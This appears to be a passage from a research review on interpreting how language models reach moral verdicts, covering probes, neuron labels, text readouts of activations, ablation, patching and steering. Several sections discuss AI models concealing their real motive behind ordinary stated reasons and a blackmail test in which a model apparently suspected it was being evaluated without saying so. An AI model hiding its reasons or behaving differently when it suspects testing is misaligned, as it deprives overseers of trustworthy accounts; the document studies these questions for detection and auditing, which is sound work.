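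To separate the change of wording from the change of verdict, researchers could collect many cases with the same alteration, which reverses the verdict in only some of them. If "exploitation" appeared mainly when the verdict reversed, that would be evidence that it contributed to the reversal. The J-lens is also easy to apply to the difference between two cases' activations because, apart from the rescaling step, its scores for the difference equal its scores for the first case minus its scores for the second. The top words are therefore those whose scores are higher in the first case by the largest margin.

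### Planting a moral rule

None of these experiments planted a moral rule, so what a test of this kind would find in ethics is still unknown. A simple version would train a model to judge by promise-keeping alone. It would call an act wrong if the act breaks a promise and permissible otherwise, whatever else is at stake. In the medicine case, its verdicts should look like this:

| | The child is dying | The child has a mild cold |
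|---|---|---|
| The parent promised the owner never to take anything | Wrong | Wrong |
| The parent made no such promise | Permissible | Permissible |

Researchers would first check that the model's verdicts on new cases follow this pattern, including cases where somebody "gave her word" and the text never uses the word "promise". Otherwise the model may have only learned to react to that word. They could also alter the model's internal representation of the promise to check that the verdicts depend on it.

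The model should also learn to give ordinary reasons, such as the child's life or the shop's property, just as the Haiku model learned to conceal its motive. Its stated reasons would then not affect the verdict. A readout that matched them would score well in a dual-lens comparison despite missing the only reason that affected the verdict. The experiment would therefore measure how often a good match is misleading.

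Finding "promise" in a readout proves little if the prompt mentions a promise, so cases without one would be a more informative test. In those cases, a model trained to judge by promises alone might still represent whether somebody has made a promise, while an ordinary model would have little reason to. The researchers could subtract the original model's activation on the same prompt from the trained model's, and use the original's NLA because its verbalizer never learned the rule. As a control, they could train a second copy to judge by harm alone and check that its readouts differ.

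An auditor who sees the readouts but not the verdicts should make the final judgement, because the four verdicts in the table are enough to identify the rule. With ten possible rules, guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The auditor should also try to identify the rule using only the prompts, and using readouts from the original model.

Success would not show that readouts can find the reasons that decide an ordinary model's verdicts. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped auditors with specially trained models, but none helped with naturally occurring behaviour. A planted rule is probably easier to find than the mixture of considerations behind an ordinary verdict, so a failure would be more informative than a success. Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting a rule that gives promises only some weight. A promise might outweigh the shop's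 property but not the child's life, for example. The auditor would then have to work out which considerations can override a promise.

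## What observation finds inside models facing moral cases

Several studies have looked inside ordinary models, with no planted rule, as they processed moral material. These studies mostly recorded activations without changing them, which can reveal which considerations a model encodes but not which ones changed its verdict. Most also used methods such as labelled neurons or linear probes rather than text readouts of activations.

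### Labelled neurons in Llama 3.1

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* audited the model using descriptions of its individual neurons from Transluce, an interpretability platform. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward block, and each has a fixed output vector that the block adds to the activation in proportion to how active the neuron is. To describe a neuron, Transluce collects the texts that activate it most strongly, has a model draft several descriptions of what activates it, and keeps the one that best predicts its activity. The descriptions therefore exist before anyone asks a moral question, whereas an NLA writes a new one for each activation.

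The audit counted a description as ethical if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "duty", "harm", "rights" or "safety". It made exceptions for 88 neurons whose descriptions used the word in another sense, such as "justice" in "criminal justice system". Anyone can rerun this rule, but the list has gaps. It matches "moral" and "consequence" but not "morally" or "consequences". It also has no words for stealing, killing or promising, so a neuron for broken promises could easily count as non-ethical. No independent human coders checked the labels.

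The researchers used 54 prompts, including the Heinz case and 31 versions of the trolley problem.

| Prompts | Number | Neurons with an ethical label | Median position of the first one | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy and questions about ethics | 17 | 5.1% | 9 | 10% |
| Role-play in a profession | 6 | 5.7% | 9 | 10% |
| Trolley problem, varying the mechanism | 15 | 5.3% | 3 | 21% |
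| Trolley problem, varying the people | 16 | 5.3% | 3 | 20% |

The share of roughly 5% is hard to interpret because the audit included no non-moral prompts, and a recipe might produce the same figure. The figure also doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers. The Heinz case is about a dying woman and an overpriced drug. The groups of neurons for medical, chemical, legal and financial terms, and for mortality, were all larger than the first group with an ethical title, but a good judgement would need most of those subjects.

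Ethical labels ranked higher in the trolley prompts than in the other prompts, but much of this difference comes from one neuron. Its label mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, and it was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. Without that label, the median rank of the first ethical neuron drops from 3 to 6 or 7, and the share of top-ten neurons with ethical labels falls to about 10%, roughly the same as for the other prompts.

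The researchers suggest that ethical neurons rank high when a prompt poses a concrete choice about harming identifiable people, and that moral vocabulary does not have this effect. This fits the Heinz case, where the first ethical neuron ranked third, and a request to rank Haidt's moral foundations, which is full of moral words but had its first ethical neuron in 78th place. It does not explain why a question about the role of the United States in world affairs had one in second place, or why the case of a surgeon who could implant false memories in a dying child had none until 37th.

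Another explanation is that the scores cover the model's reply as well as the prompt. If the model responds to a trolley problem by writing about utilitarianism, a neuron for utilitarianism will rank high whether or not it was active before the reply began. Readouts taken after an explanation have the same copying problem.

### What a neuron's rank leaves out

The ranking divides each neuron's activity $a_i$ by an extreme value $q_i$ for that neuron, which it exceeds only about once in 100,000 tokens:

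$$\text{score}_i = \frac{a_i}{q_i}$$

A neuron's direct push towards "justified" over "wrong" in the medicine case is a different quantity. Leaving aside the final rescaling, it is

$$a_i \, \big(w_i \cdot (u_{\text{justified}} - u_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector. The score contains nothing about $w_i$, so it can't indicate how far the neuron moves the verdict, or in which direction.

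Suppose a neuron labelled "ethical dilemmas" has an activity of 2 and an extreme value of 0.2, so it scores 2 / 0.2 = 10. If the product of its output vector and the deciding direction is only 0.01, its push is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. A neuron labelled "medical costs" whose activity and extreme value are both 5 scores only 1, but if its product is 0.3, its push is 1.5, or 75 times as large. Neurons can also affect the verdict through later layers, which the score doesn't include either.

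### Five lives against one

The 31 trolley prompts all set five lives against one. In 15 of them, the researchers varied how someone could divert the trolley, for example with a lever, a bribe or a military order. In the other 16, they kept the lever and varied the people, such as five strangers against the user's sibling. They detected no difference between the two sets in how high the ethical neurons ranked.

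The other neurons near the top did change with the wording. A neuron for "override" ranked high when the mechanism was a software override. A neuron for pulling levers was among the five highest non-ethical neurons in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. This is as expected, because all 16 contain the word "lever". The researchers also chose to test this neuron after seeing the lists.

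They propose that the vocabulary of the setting selects a frame, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. They acknowledge that simple word matching would produce the same lists. Some of the mechanisms also matter morally. Bribing a bystander is a different act from pulling a lever, so different answers would not necessarily come from the wording.

The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 replies and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It recommended doing nothing in one, where the trolley threatened five wealthy people and diverting it would kill a homeless person. For that prompt, the first ethical neuron on the list ranked eighth. When the researchers swapped the groups, the model recommended diverting the trolley, and the first ethical neuron ranked second. The researchers collected the neuron lists and the verdicts from different replies, in separate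 sessions and with some randomness in the model's choice of words, so these results don't show that the two changes are connected.

They also couldn't repeat each prompt because the service was unstable, so they can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. Two of their prompts happen to have the same words and differ only in spacing. The first ethical neuron ranked fourth for one and second for the other, and the two prompts shared only six of their top ten neurons. The gap between medians of 3 and 9 rests on many prompts, so it is less vulnerable to this kind of variation than conclusions about a single dilemma, which are unreliable.

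### Probes for moral theories

A linear probe needs no descriptions of neurons, but somebody has to choose its categories. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models work through 1,200 short moral scenarios in four written steps: identifying the issue, considering intentions and context, looking at the case from several perspectives, and reaching a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories: Kant's ethics of duty, act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. The last two are both based on agreement. Contractualism bases morality on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism bases it on rules self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

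The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of replies kept the same leader throughout. The leading theory in a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis, or in how the scoring model divided the points, could produce a new leader.

For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers also trained probes to predict the division of points from the activation at the last token of each step. They measured the error with KL divergence,

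$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} y_k \log \frac{y_k}{\hat{y}_k}$$

where $y_k$ is the share of points for theory $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probe's prediction. A perfect prediction gives 0.

| Model | Best layer | Probe's error | Error from the step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 of 81 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 of 81 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The last column is an important baseline. All the models leaned towards utilitarianism in the third step, perhaps because the instruction to consider several perspectives led them to compare outcomes. Someone could therefore make a reasonable guess from the step number alone. Reading the activation reduced the error by a further 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, a real but modest improvement.

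The improvement also has a simpler possible explanation. The activation comes from the end of a step the model has already written, and the points come from the words of that same step, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the text has just mentioned duties or consequences. Probing the activation at the end of the prompt, before the first step, would avoid this.

The labels may also be unreliable. Human annotators divided the points similarly to the scoring model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. But when the points are spread widely, cosine similarity can be high even if agreement is weak. If the scoring model gave the theories 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, an annotator who gave 20 to each would reach 0.89 without reading the text.

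The theories in a reply may still be related to how easily the model's verdict can be changed. Huang and colleagues tried to persuade the two models to change their verdicts in 40 cases, using three kinds of pressure in each. The models changed or modified their position in 88.3% of attempts when their reasoning had switched between theories, and in 68.3% when it had stayed with one. The statistical test treated all 120 attempts as independent, although three came from each case, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.015 suggests.

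The probes also don't identify the layers that matter for the answer. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers were almost as easy to read as the best one. The researchers estimated that adding a vector would reduce switching most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the best layers for reading. They based this estimate on the probes, without running the rest of the model, so it is weak evidence of where steering works. But it does illustrate that the layer where information is easiest to read need not be the one where it is easiest to change.

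### How moral distinctions are arranged

A probe also gives a direction in activation space, and the angles between directions can indicate how a model separates moral ideas. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three small OLMo models that had not been trained as assistants. The probes covered six categories from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, the probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length and topic.

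In the main model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. It would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the categories as unrelated. Six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, averaged only 0.013. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct but share a component. That component might be emotional charge, because moral sentences are often emotional too, and the study did not control for this.

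The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, because they protect individuals, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity form another, because they hold communities together. The directions did not show this grouping. However, six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test's lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and it could not have confirmed the theory at the usual threshold of 0.05.

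A direction for "care" may also not capture the model's general idea of care. As a check on a larger model, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions from published moral vignettes and compared them with those from the original sentences. The two directions for each category had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different categories within the original sentences had an average cosine of 0.41. A care direction thus tended to resemble directions for other categories from the same texts more than it resembled the care direction from different texts. The vignette directions were probably noisy, with just five vignettes per category, which would lower the cosines. Even so, researchers who find a "care direction" should test it on texts from another source before calling it that.

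The study also examined dilemmas in which two categories conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. This sets care against authority. If the model represented the dilemma as a combination of the two, its direction $\hat{w}$ would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. The share that does so is

$$S = \left\lVert \text{proj}_{\text{plane}} \, \hat{w} \right\rVert^2$$

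On average, this share was about 12%, compared with 4% for planes made from unrelated categories. The remaining 88% doesn't justify the study's conclusion that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The study says much of the remainder probably reflects a difference in style, since the dilemmas are little stories and the other sentences are plain statements. It also never asked the models for a judgement, so its results can't show whether they had already reached one.

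When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the six categories, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A trained probe finds the categories easily, but they account for little of the difference between activations. So an NLA description could leave out whether a case is about care or authority with little harm to the reconstruction, even if a simple probe could read this from the same activation.

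### Fixed categories and open text

Researchers know what a probe is meant to detect and can measure how often it is wrong on new cases, but it can't return anything outside its categories. The probes for moral theories always divide 100% among the same five theories, so they would produce a moral profile even for text with no moral content, such as a recipe. In the medicine case, they have no category for the family's ability to repay the shop, the asker's occupation or the impression that the question comes from an exam.

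An NLA's description can mention any of these. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions include user traits inferable from context, such as gender and occupation. That would be useful for studying a model that changes its reasons to suit the person asking. But when a description contains a claim nobody anticipated, there is no existing error rate for it.

Probes can help check NLA descriptions. If a description mentioned repayment, a researcher could write pairs of cases in which a family can or can't repay the shop, train a probe on some pairs and test it on others with different wording. If the probe did no better than chance, the description would look doubtful, though the information might still be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. If the probe succeeded, that would show only that the model encodes repayment.

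### The blackmail test

In one test from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It refused on ethical grounds, while NLA descriptions of its activations suggested that it suspected a test. Open text can include such a suspicion, but no set of moral categories would have. The model sometimes wrote this down too, but the most interesting cases for studying stated reasons are those in which the suspicion appeared only in the descriptions.

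In another part of the audit, researchers could trace an NLA finding to its source. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. One conversation mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then found evidence of the cause that did not depend on the NLA: faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

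There is no comparable record of whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that ought to affect that belief. Suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often for test conversations than for real conversations with users, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld report that steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested also changed how often suspicion appeared, in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can identify suspicions that a model does not state.

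Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but the same results would follow if that state represented only that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Steering doesn't resolve this, because a vector that separates tests from ordinary conversations could represent artificiality as well as any belief about being tested.

Separating the two readings would require artificial prompts that are obviously not tests of the model, and realistic prompts that contain evidence of a test. In the first kind, a teacher might ask for help improving a stilted exam question about stealing medicine. If suspicion of a test appeared in the descriptions here too, they would probably be responding to artificiality. In the second kind, ordinary-looking work emails could mention an ongoing evaluation of the assistant. If suspicion of a test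 appeared in these descriptions, artificial style could not be the reason, although the NLA might just be repeating the word "evaluation". The two readings are also hard to separate in principle, because artificiality is good evidence of a test, and a model that believed it was being tested would presumably base that belief on it.

The difference matters for the moral verdict. A model that represents the engineer as fictional has less reason to refuse, because blackmail would harm nobody, but one that represents testers as watching may have more reason to refuse, if its training has rewarded good behaviour in tests. So the suspicion could push the verdict either towards refusal or away from it.

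### Why a suspicion does not make the ethical reason idle

Finding an unstated influence on a model's decision doesn't show that its stated reason had no influence. Evidence that the model suspected a test in the blackmail scenario therefore doesn't establish that its ethical explanation for refusing was a pretence. A person who returns extra change in a shop may have noticed the security camera and still have returned the money out of honesty.

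Suppose, for simplicity, that the influences on the model's choice add up, and that it refuses to blackmail if the total is above zero. The instructions and circumstances in the prompt contribute −2, a push towards blackmail. The table gives four possible models with invented numbers.

| Ethical reason | Suspicion | Total | Without the suspicion | Without the ethical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
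| +3 | +1 | +2, refuses | +1, refuses | −1, blackmails |
| +1 | +3 | +2, refuses | −1, blackmails | +1, refuses |
| +3 | +3 | +4, refuses | +1, refuses | +1, refuses |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | +1, refuses | −0.5, blackmails | −0.5, blackmails |

All four models refuse and could give the same ethical explanation, and a perfect readout would find both the ethical reason and the suspicion in each. It would be fair to say that the suspicion decided the refusal only in the second model, and even there the ethical reason contributes something. In the third model, either influence is enough by itself, so the model would still refuse if just one were removed, and each would look irrelevant when tested this way.

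The realistic versions of the test offer a partial check that doesn't require changing any activations. If the model kept refusing as the prompts became more realistic and the suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions, it would be more likely to resemble the first or third model than the second or fourth. But rewriting a prompt can also change the moral case, for example by making the harm to the engineer more vivid. The descriptions also sometimes miss a suspicion that the model has written down, so its absence from them is poor evidence that it has gone.

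## What happens to the verdict when moral representations are changed

Rewriting a prompt can change many of a model's representations, so researchers test whether one of them affects the verdict by keeping the prompt the same and altering the activations. They can remove part of an activation (ablation), replace that part with the corresponding part from another prompt (activation patching), or add a vector to the activation (steering).

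### Removing, copying and adding

Suppose that $v$ is a vector of length 1, pointing in the direction along which a model represents that the family can repay the shop. Ablation removes that direction from the activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose a toy activation has two numbers, (2, 3), with repayment in the first and the danger to the child in the second. If the deciding direction is (0.5, 1), the model's preference for "justified" over "wrong" is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, and ablating repayment lowers it to 3. If another model has the same activation but a deciding direction of (0, 1), its preference is 3 with or without repayment. A perfect readout would mention repayment for both models, because their activations are identical, but repayment affects only the first model's preference.

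Researchers also ablate whole components, such as attention heads. They often replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can produce an activation unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

Patching needs two prompts, for example one in which the family can repay the shop and one in which it can't. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, but at one layer and position substitutes the activation from the first. If $p$ is the preference for "justified", the share of the difference that the substitution recovers is

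$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{can't repay}}}{p_{\text{can repay}} - p_{\text{can't repay}}}$$

If the preferences are 4 and 1 without patching and 2.5 with it, $R$ is 0.5. The substituted activation carries over everything that differs between the prompts, so the prompts should differ as little as possible.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$. It shows whether the verdict can respond to repayment, while ablation shows whether the verdict depends on a representation of repayment that is already there. If the model never represented repayment, $v \cdot h$ is zero and ablation changes nothing, but steering still adds $\alpha v$.

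### A framing that the pretrained model doesn't use

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) is the best demonstration that a model can encode something moral without using it. The paper compares two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The pretrained version was trained only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

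Each of the 100 dilemmas, half from the series *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one dilemma, a man destroys the outside world to save his people. The sympathetic version is his own account, in which other nations have agreed to exterminate his people and he has found no other way to save them. In the condemning version, the narrator is a refugee boy whose village the man crushes.

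The models had to say whether the actions were justified. Konrad and colleagues took the logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before it computes probabilities, and subtracted the one for "No" from the one for "Yes". They then compared the results for the sympathetic and condemning versions, and trained linear probes to identify the version from the activation at the last token.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
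|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version (logits) | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment of framing with the verdict at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Both models encoded the framing, but it affected only the tuned model's answers. The tuned model's shift of 12.18 logits multiplied the odds of "Yes" against "No" by nearly 200,000. The pretrained model's shift was indistinguishable from zero.

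The alignment in the last row is the cosine of the angle between the framing direction and the deciding direction between "Yes" and "No". To get the framing direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the condemning versions from the average for the sympathetic ones. The angle was about 88 degrees in the pretrained model and 72 in the tuned one. Using unrounded values, the tuned model's cosine was 8.4 times the pretrained model's.

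An accurate readout of the pretrained model could therefore name something that had no effect on its answer. For example, an NLA might describe one of these activations as a sympathetic account of a man with no alternative. The description would be true, and a probe would confirm it. If the model then said "Yes" and gave the lack of an alternative as its reason, the description would match that reason too. But the condemning version would have produced about the same preference for "Yes". This is an inference from Konrad and colleagues' probes, since they used no NLA or J-lens. A better readout would not avoid the problem.

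The researchers also showed that the framing representation affects the tuned model's answer. They patched activations at layer 20 in the 83 dilemmas where the two versions differed by at least 2 logits. Putting the condemning activation into the sympathetic version moved the answer 89% of the way to the condemning one, while the reverse substitution moved it 52% of the way to the sympathetic one. They attribute this asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn, since even the abstract versions averaged −8 logits. Separately, averaging out ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while ablating ten random heads made almost no difference.

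The low cosine alignment is weaker evidence than the unchanged answers that the pretrained model didn't use the framing, because a representation can affect the answer without pointing along the deciding direction. In the tuned model, the alignment at layer 20 was still below 0.05, yet removing four dimensions that carried the framing, all at right angles to the deciding direction, reduced the shift by 82%. Later layers must have turned this information into a preference for "Yes" or "No". Low alignment alone doesn't rule out the same kind of process in the pretrained model.

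The pretrained result may also depend on the question format. A model that only continues text might not treat a yes-or-no question as something to answer, and would then hardly have a verdict for the framing to influence. When Liga and colleagues gave pretrained models sentences to complete instead, the models clearly distinguished good conduct from bad. The contrast between pretrained and tuned models also comes from a single pair. All ten tuned models in the study shifted towards "Yes" with the sympathetic framing, by 3.6 to 17.8 logits, but only Gemma-3-4B had a pretrained counterpart. *Decoded but Unused* therefore shows that this gap can occur, but not how often.

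"Framing" also covers more than a single consideration. The sympathetic version has a kinder tone, but it also mentions a threat of extermination that the boy doesn't know about. The tuned model could have responded to that threat, to the narrator or to the emotional language. Tone is unlikely to explain most of the shift, which was still 10.78 logits in a subset of ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary. The equivalent in the medicine case would be to compare the parent's account with the shopkeeper's, and we couldn't tell from a difference between the verdicts which consideration caused it.

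### Do moral verdicts have their own machinery?

Liga and colleagues used patching and ablation to test whether the parts of a model that produce a moral answer respond to moral content, to judgements of any kind, or only to the word "morally". They tested 14 small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half pretrained and half instruction-tuned, on 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens. The table gives four shortened examples.

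| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | Inspecting a tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host |
| Descriptive | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

Two further kinds concerned taste and the use of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs that at least four annotators classified as intended. Each phrase appeared once with the ending "is morally" and once with just "is". The score was the probability of 14 favourable words, such as "justified", minus the probability of 14 unfavourable ones.

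The researchers copied each attention head's output, one head at a time, from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase. They divided the resulting change in score by the total for all heads, because almost every head has a larger raw effect on moral pairs. Without this step, 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model looked specifically moral. In each model, they selected ten heads that stood out on an earlier set of moral pairs. They then compared those heads' share of the effect on new moral pairs with their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence.

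The heads that move a moral answer account for about the same share of the effect when a model judges a breach of another kind of norm, such as forgetting a tent. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). With "morally" in the prompt, ablating these heads removed 23% of the preference for the better phrase in moral cases and 28% in cases about other norms. Their role is not limited to judging conduct, because without "morally" they accounted for just as large a share when the phrases described something good or bad that merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

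The heads also mattered for sentences the researchers hadn't written. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, ablating them removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for random sets of ten heads. But when models had to choose between two phrases by answering A or B, ablating the heads had a larger effect than every random set in only six or seven of the 14 models. The way a model expresses its verdict can affect which components matter, so a dual-lens comparison with one-word answers should run its interventions on those same answers.

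The word "morally" can make a feature's label seriously misleading. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded nearly as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a moral phrase, and barely responded when a moral phrase ended in "is". A researcher who found such a feature active in the medicine prompt might well call it a moral feature, although it would respond about as strongly to a sentence about crops that ended in "morally".

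### A clear signal with a small effect

The models represent which standard applies. When prompted to complete "[phrase] is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the phrases. Guessing at random among the five standards would match the annotators for 20%.

Liga and colleagues also fitted a J-lens to the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used prompts without the word "morally" and measured how much probability the lens assigned to moral words. At the best layer, this probability separated moral phrases from the other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99.

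AUC measures how consistently one group of scores outranks another. Suppose that three moral phrases score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and two phrases about etiquette score 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a moral phrase with an etiquette phrase, and the moral phrase scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing every score by a thousand would leave it unchanged. Even a perfect AUC can therefore come from tiny differences in the activations, and AUC does not measure what the model does with those differences.

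The researchers then ablated the J-lens direction for the moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this lowered the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2% to 11%, so a nearly perfect signal accounted for a small part of the verdict. Other judgements in those models changed less or not at all, so the effect seems specific to moral content. The researchers derived the direction from the category words, not the test phrases, so they didn't fit it to the result.

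This result fits the earlier finding by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text after losing its strongest J-space content. It is weaker evidence about specific considerations, such as "child" or "property", because the ablated direction represents that a matter is moral, and the model could need those considerations much more than it needs that label. The researchers also altered only one layer and position at a time, so the model may have recovered some of the information from other layers or positions.

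Attention heads also contain readable information that appears to have little effect on the verdict. A classifier identified the standard at stake in 83% of cases from the output of the ten selected heads, and in 83% from the output of ten random heads. Ablating random sets of heads had little effect on the verdict, so how easily someone can read a category from a component is a poor guide to what the component contributes.

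A comparison of closely matched situations comes closest to testing a single consideration. In one phrase, someone drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt, and in the matching phrase, they leave their own unfastened. The models judged the danger to the child clearly more harshly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt ending, and never the reverse. Ablating neurons that respond differently to moral phrases lowered the preference for both versions by similar amounts, except for a difference of one or two percentage points in the two largest Llama models. The researchers could read from the activations who was in danger, but could not find components that explained why this affected the answer.

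### Steering along moral foundations

Steering produces larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested another set of 14 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built a vector for each of five moral foundations, such as care and authority, from about 200 short scenarios per foundation. The care vector, for example, is the average activation for care scenarios minus the average for contrasting ones.

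The researchers added these vectors while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the vector, and fell when they subtracted it. Steering with small groups of sparse autoencoder features had an equal or larger effect in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried. The count of 68 is somewhat inflated because they used the layer with the best dose–response relationship for each model.

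Pretrained models account for 35 of the combinations, so at least 33 of the successes must have been in pretrained models. Moral representations can therefore influence a pretrained model's answers, which is another reason not to generalise from Gemma-3-4B. Tuning also does not always strengthen this influence. It made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive to steering, but reduced the responsiveness of all four Qwen models by a factor of two to four.

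A change in a questionnaire rating also may not change the verdict. A model that rates compassion higher after steering may still call the theft wrong. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured something closer to a verdict, the probability of choosing an action that breaks a moral rule, such as killing. The study steered models to control how much a change in the circumstances affected that choice.

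A bigger difficulty is that a vector may do something more general than its name suggests. Liga and colleagues computed the average difference between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of their non-moral norms, such as greeting a host versus avoiding one. Adding this vector made all 14 models judge moral conduct, manners and harvests more favourably. It would presumably also make them judge the medicine theft more favourably, without representing anything about children or shops.

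*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested the same problem with whole ethical theories. It recorded activations in three open models under a neutral instruction and under one that defined a framework, then turned the differences into steering vectors. Steered replies got credit for applying the framework, but not for merely naming it or reaching its usual verdict. It found that the vectors for competing frameworks were interchangeable. If a rival theory's vector has the same effect, a change in the reply is not evidence that a vector represents the particular theory it is named after.

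### Steering with an edited description

The vectors in these studies come from sets of example texts. An NLA can produce one from a change of wording, as in the couplet experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description. They scaled the difference $\Delta$ between the two reconstructions before adding it to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

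The fraction scales $\Delta$ to length 1, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the activation. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, the model never ended the couplet with "rabbit", but some completions were partly incoherent, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

In the odd-number experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions and averaged the resulting differences. The averaged vector had more effect than a random one, but a random vector is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is likely to lie almost at right angles to anything the model uses, whereas even an irrelevant edit produces a vector with some meaning. In the informal arithmetic study, edits from unrelated problems corrected almost as many answers as edits from the problem itself.

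The odd-number result is also open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that the model may react to the edit as it would to a new sentence in the prompt. The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector that affects the model's behaviour, but the original state could still have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers.

$\Delta$ depends on the original activation only through the text of the description, so the experiment can also appear to confirm a false claim about that activation. Suppose the verbalizer invents the claim that the family can repay the shop. Changing it to "can never repay the shop" would produce much the same vector as if the claim had accurately described the activation, and the model might well become less favourable towards the theft.

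Researchers can test how much the description contributes by replacing it with text written by someone who hasn't seen the activation. *VERS* (2026), a later method that steers mathematical reasoning by editing NLA descriptions, shows why this control is needed. It edits descriptions at points where a model is about to check its work, and one version used 30% to 35% fewer tokens on 400 test questions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try generic hand-written texts, so they can't say whether the descriptions were necessary. Editing a description can evidently help steer a model even if nobody knows whether the description was accurate.

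### A test for one moral consideration

In the medicine case, the researcher would steer with the difference between "can repay the shop later" and "can never repay the shop". Before running the model, the researcher would write down the prediction that its preference for "justified" over "wrong" will fall. Measuring this preference from the logits is better than counting verdicts because it can detect a fall too small to reverse the verdict.

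As a control, the researcher could make an edit that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding to the description that the shop is on a corner and then changing "corner" to "square". Both vectors need the same length, which the formula above ensures, but scaling can also turn a negligible difference into a large change to the activations. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, making one claim false hardly changed the reconstruction, so a scaled difference might mostly reflect incidental differences in wording. The researcher should therefore report each vector's length before scaling and average the vector over several descriptions.

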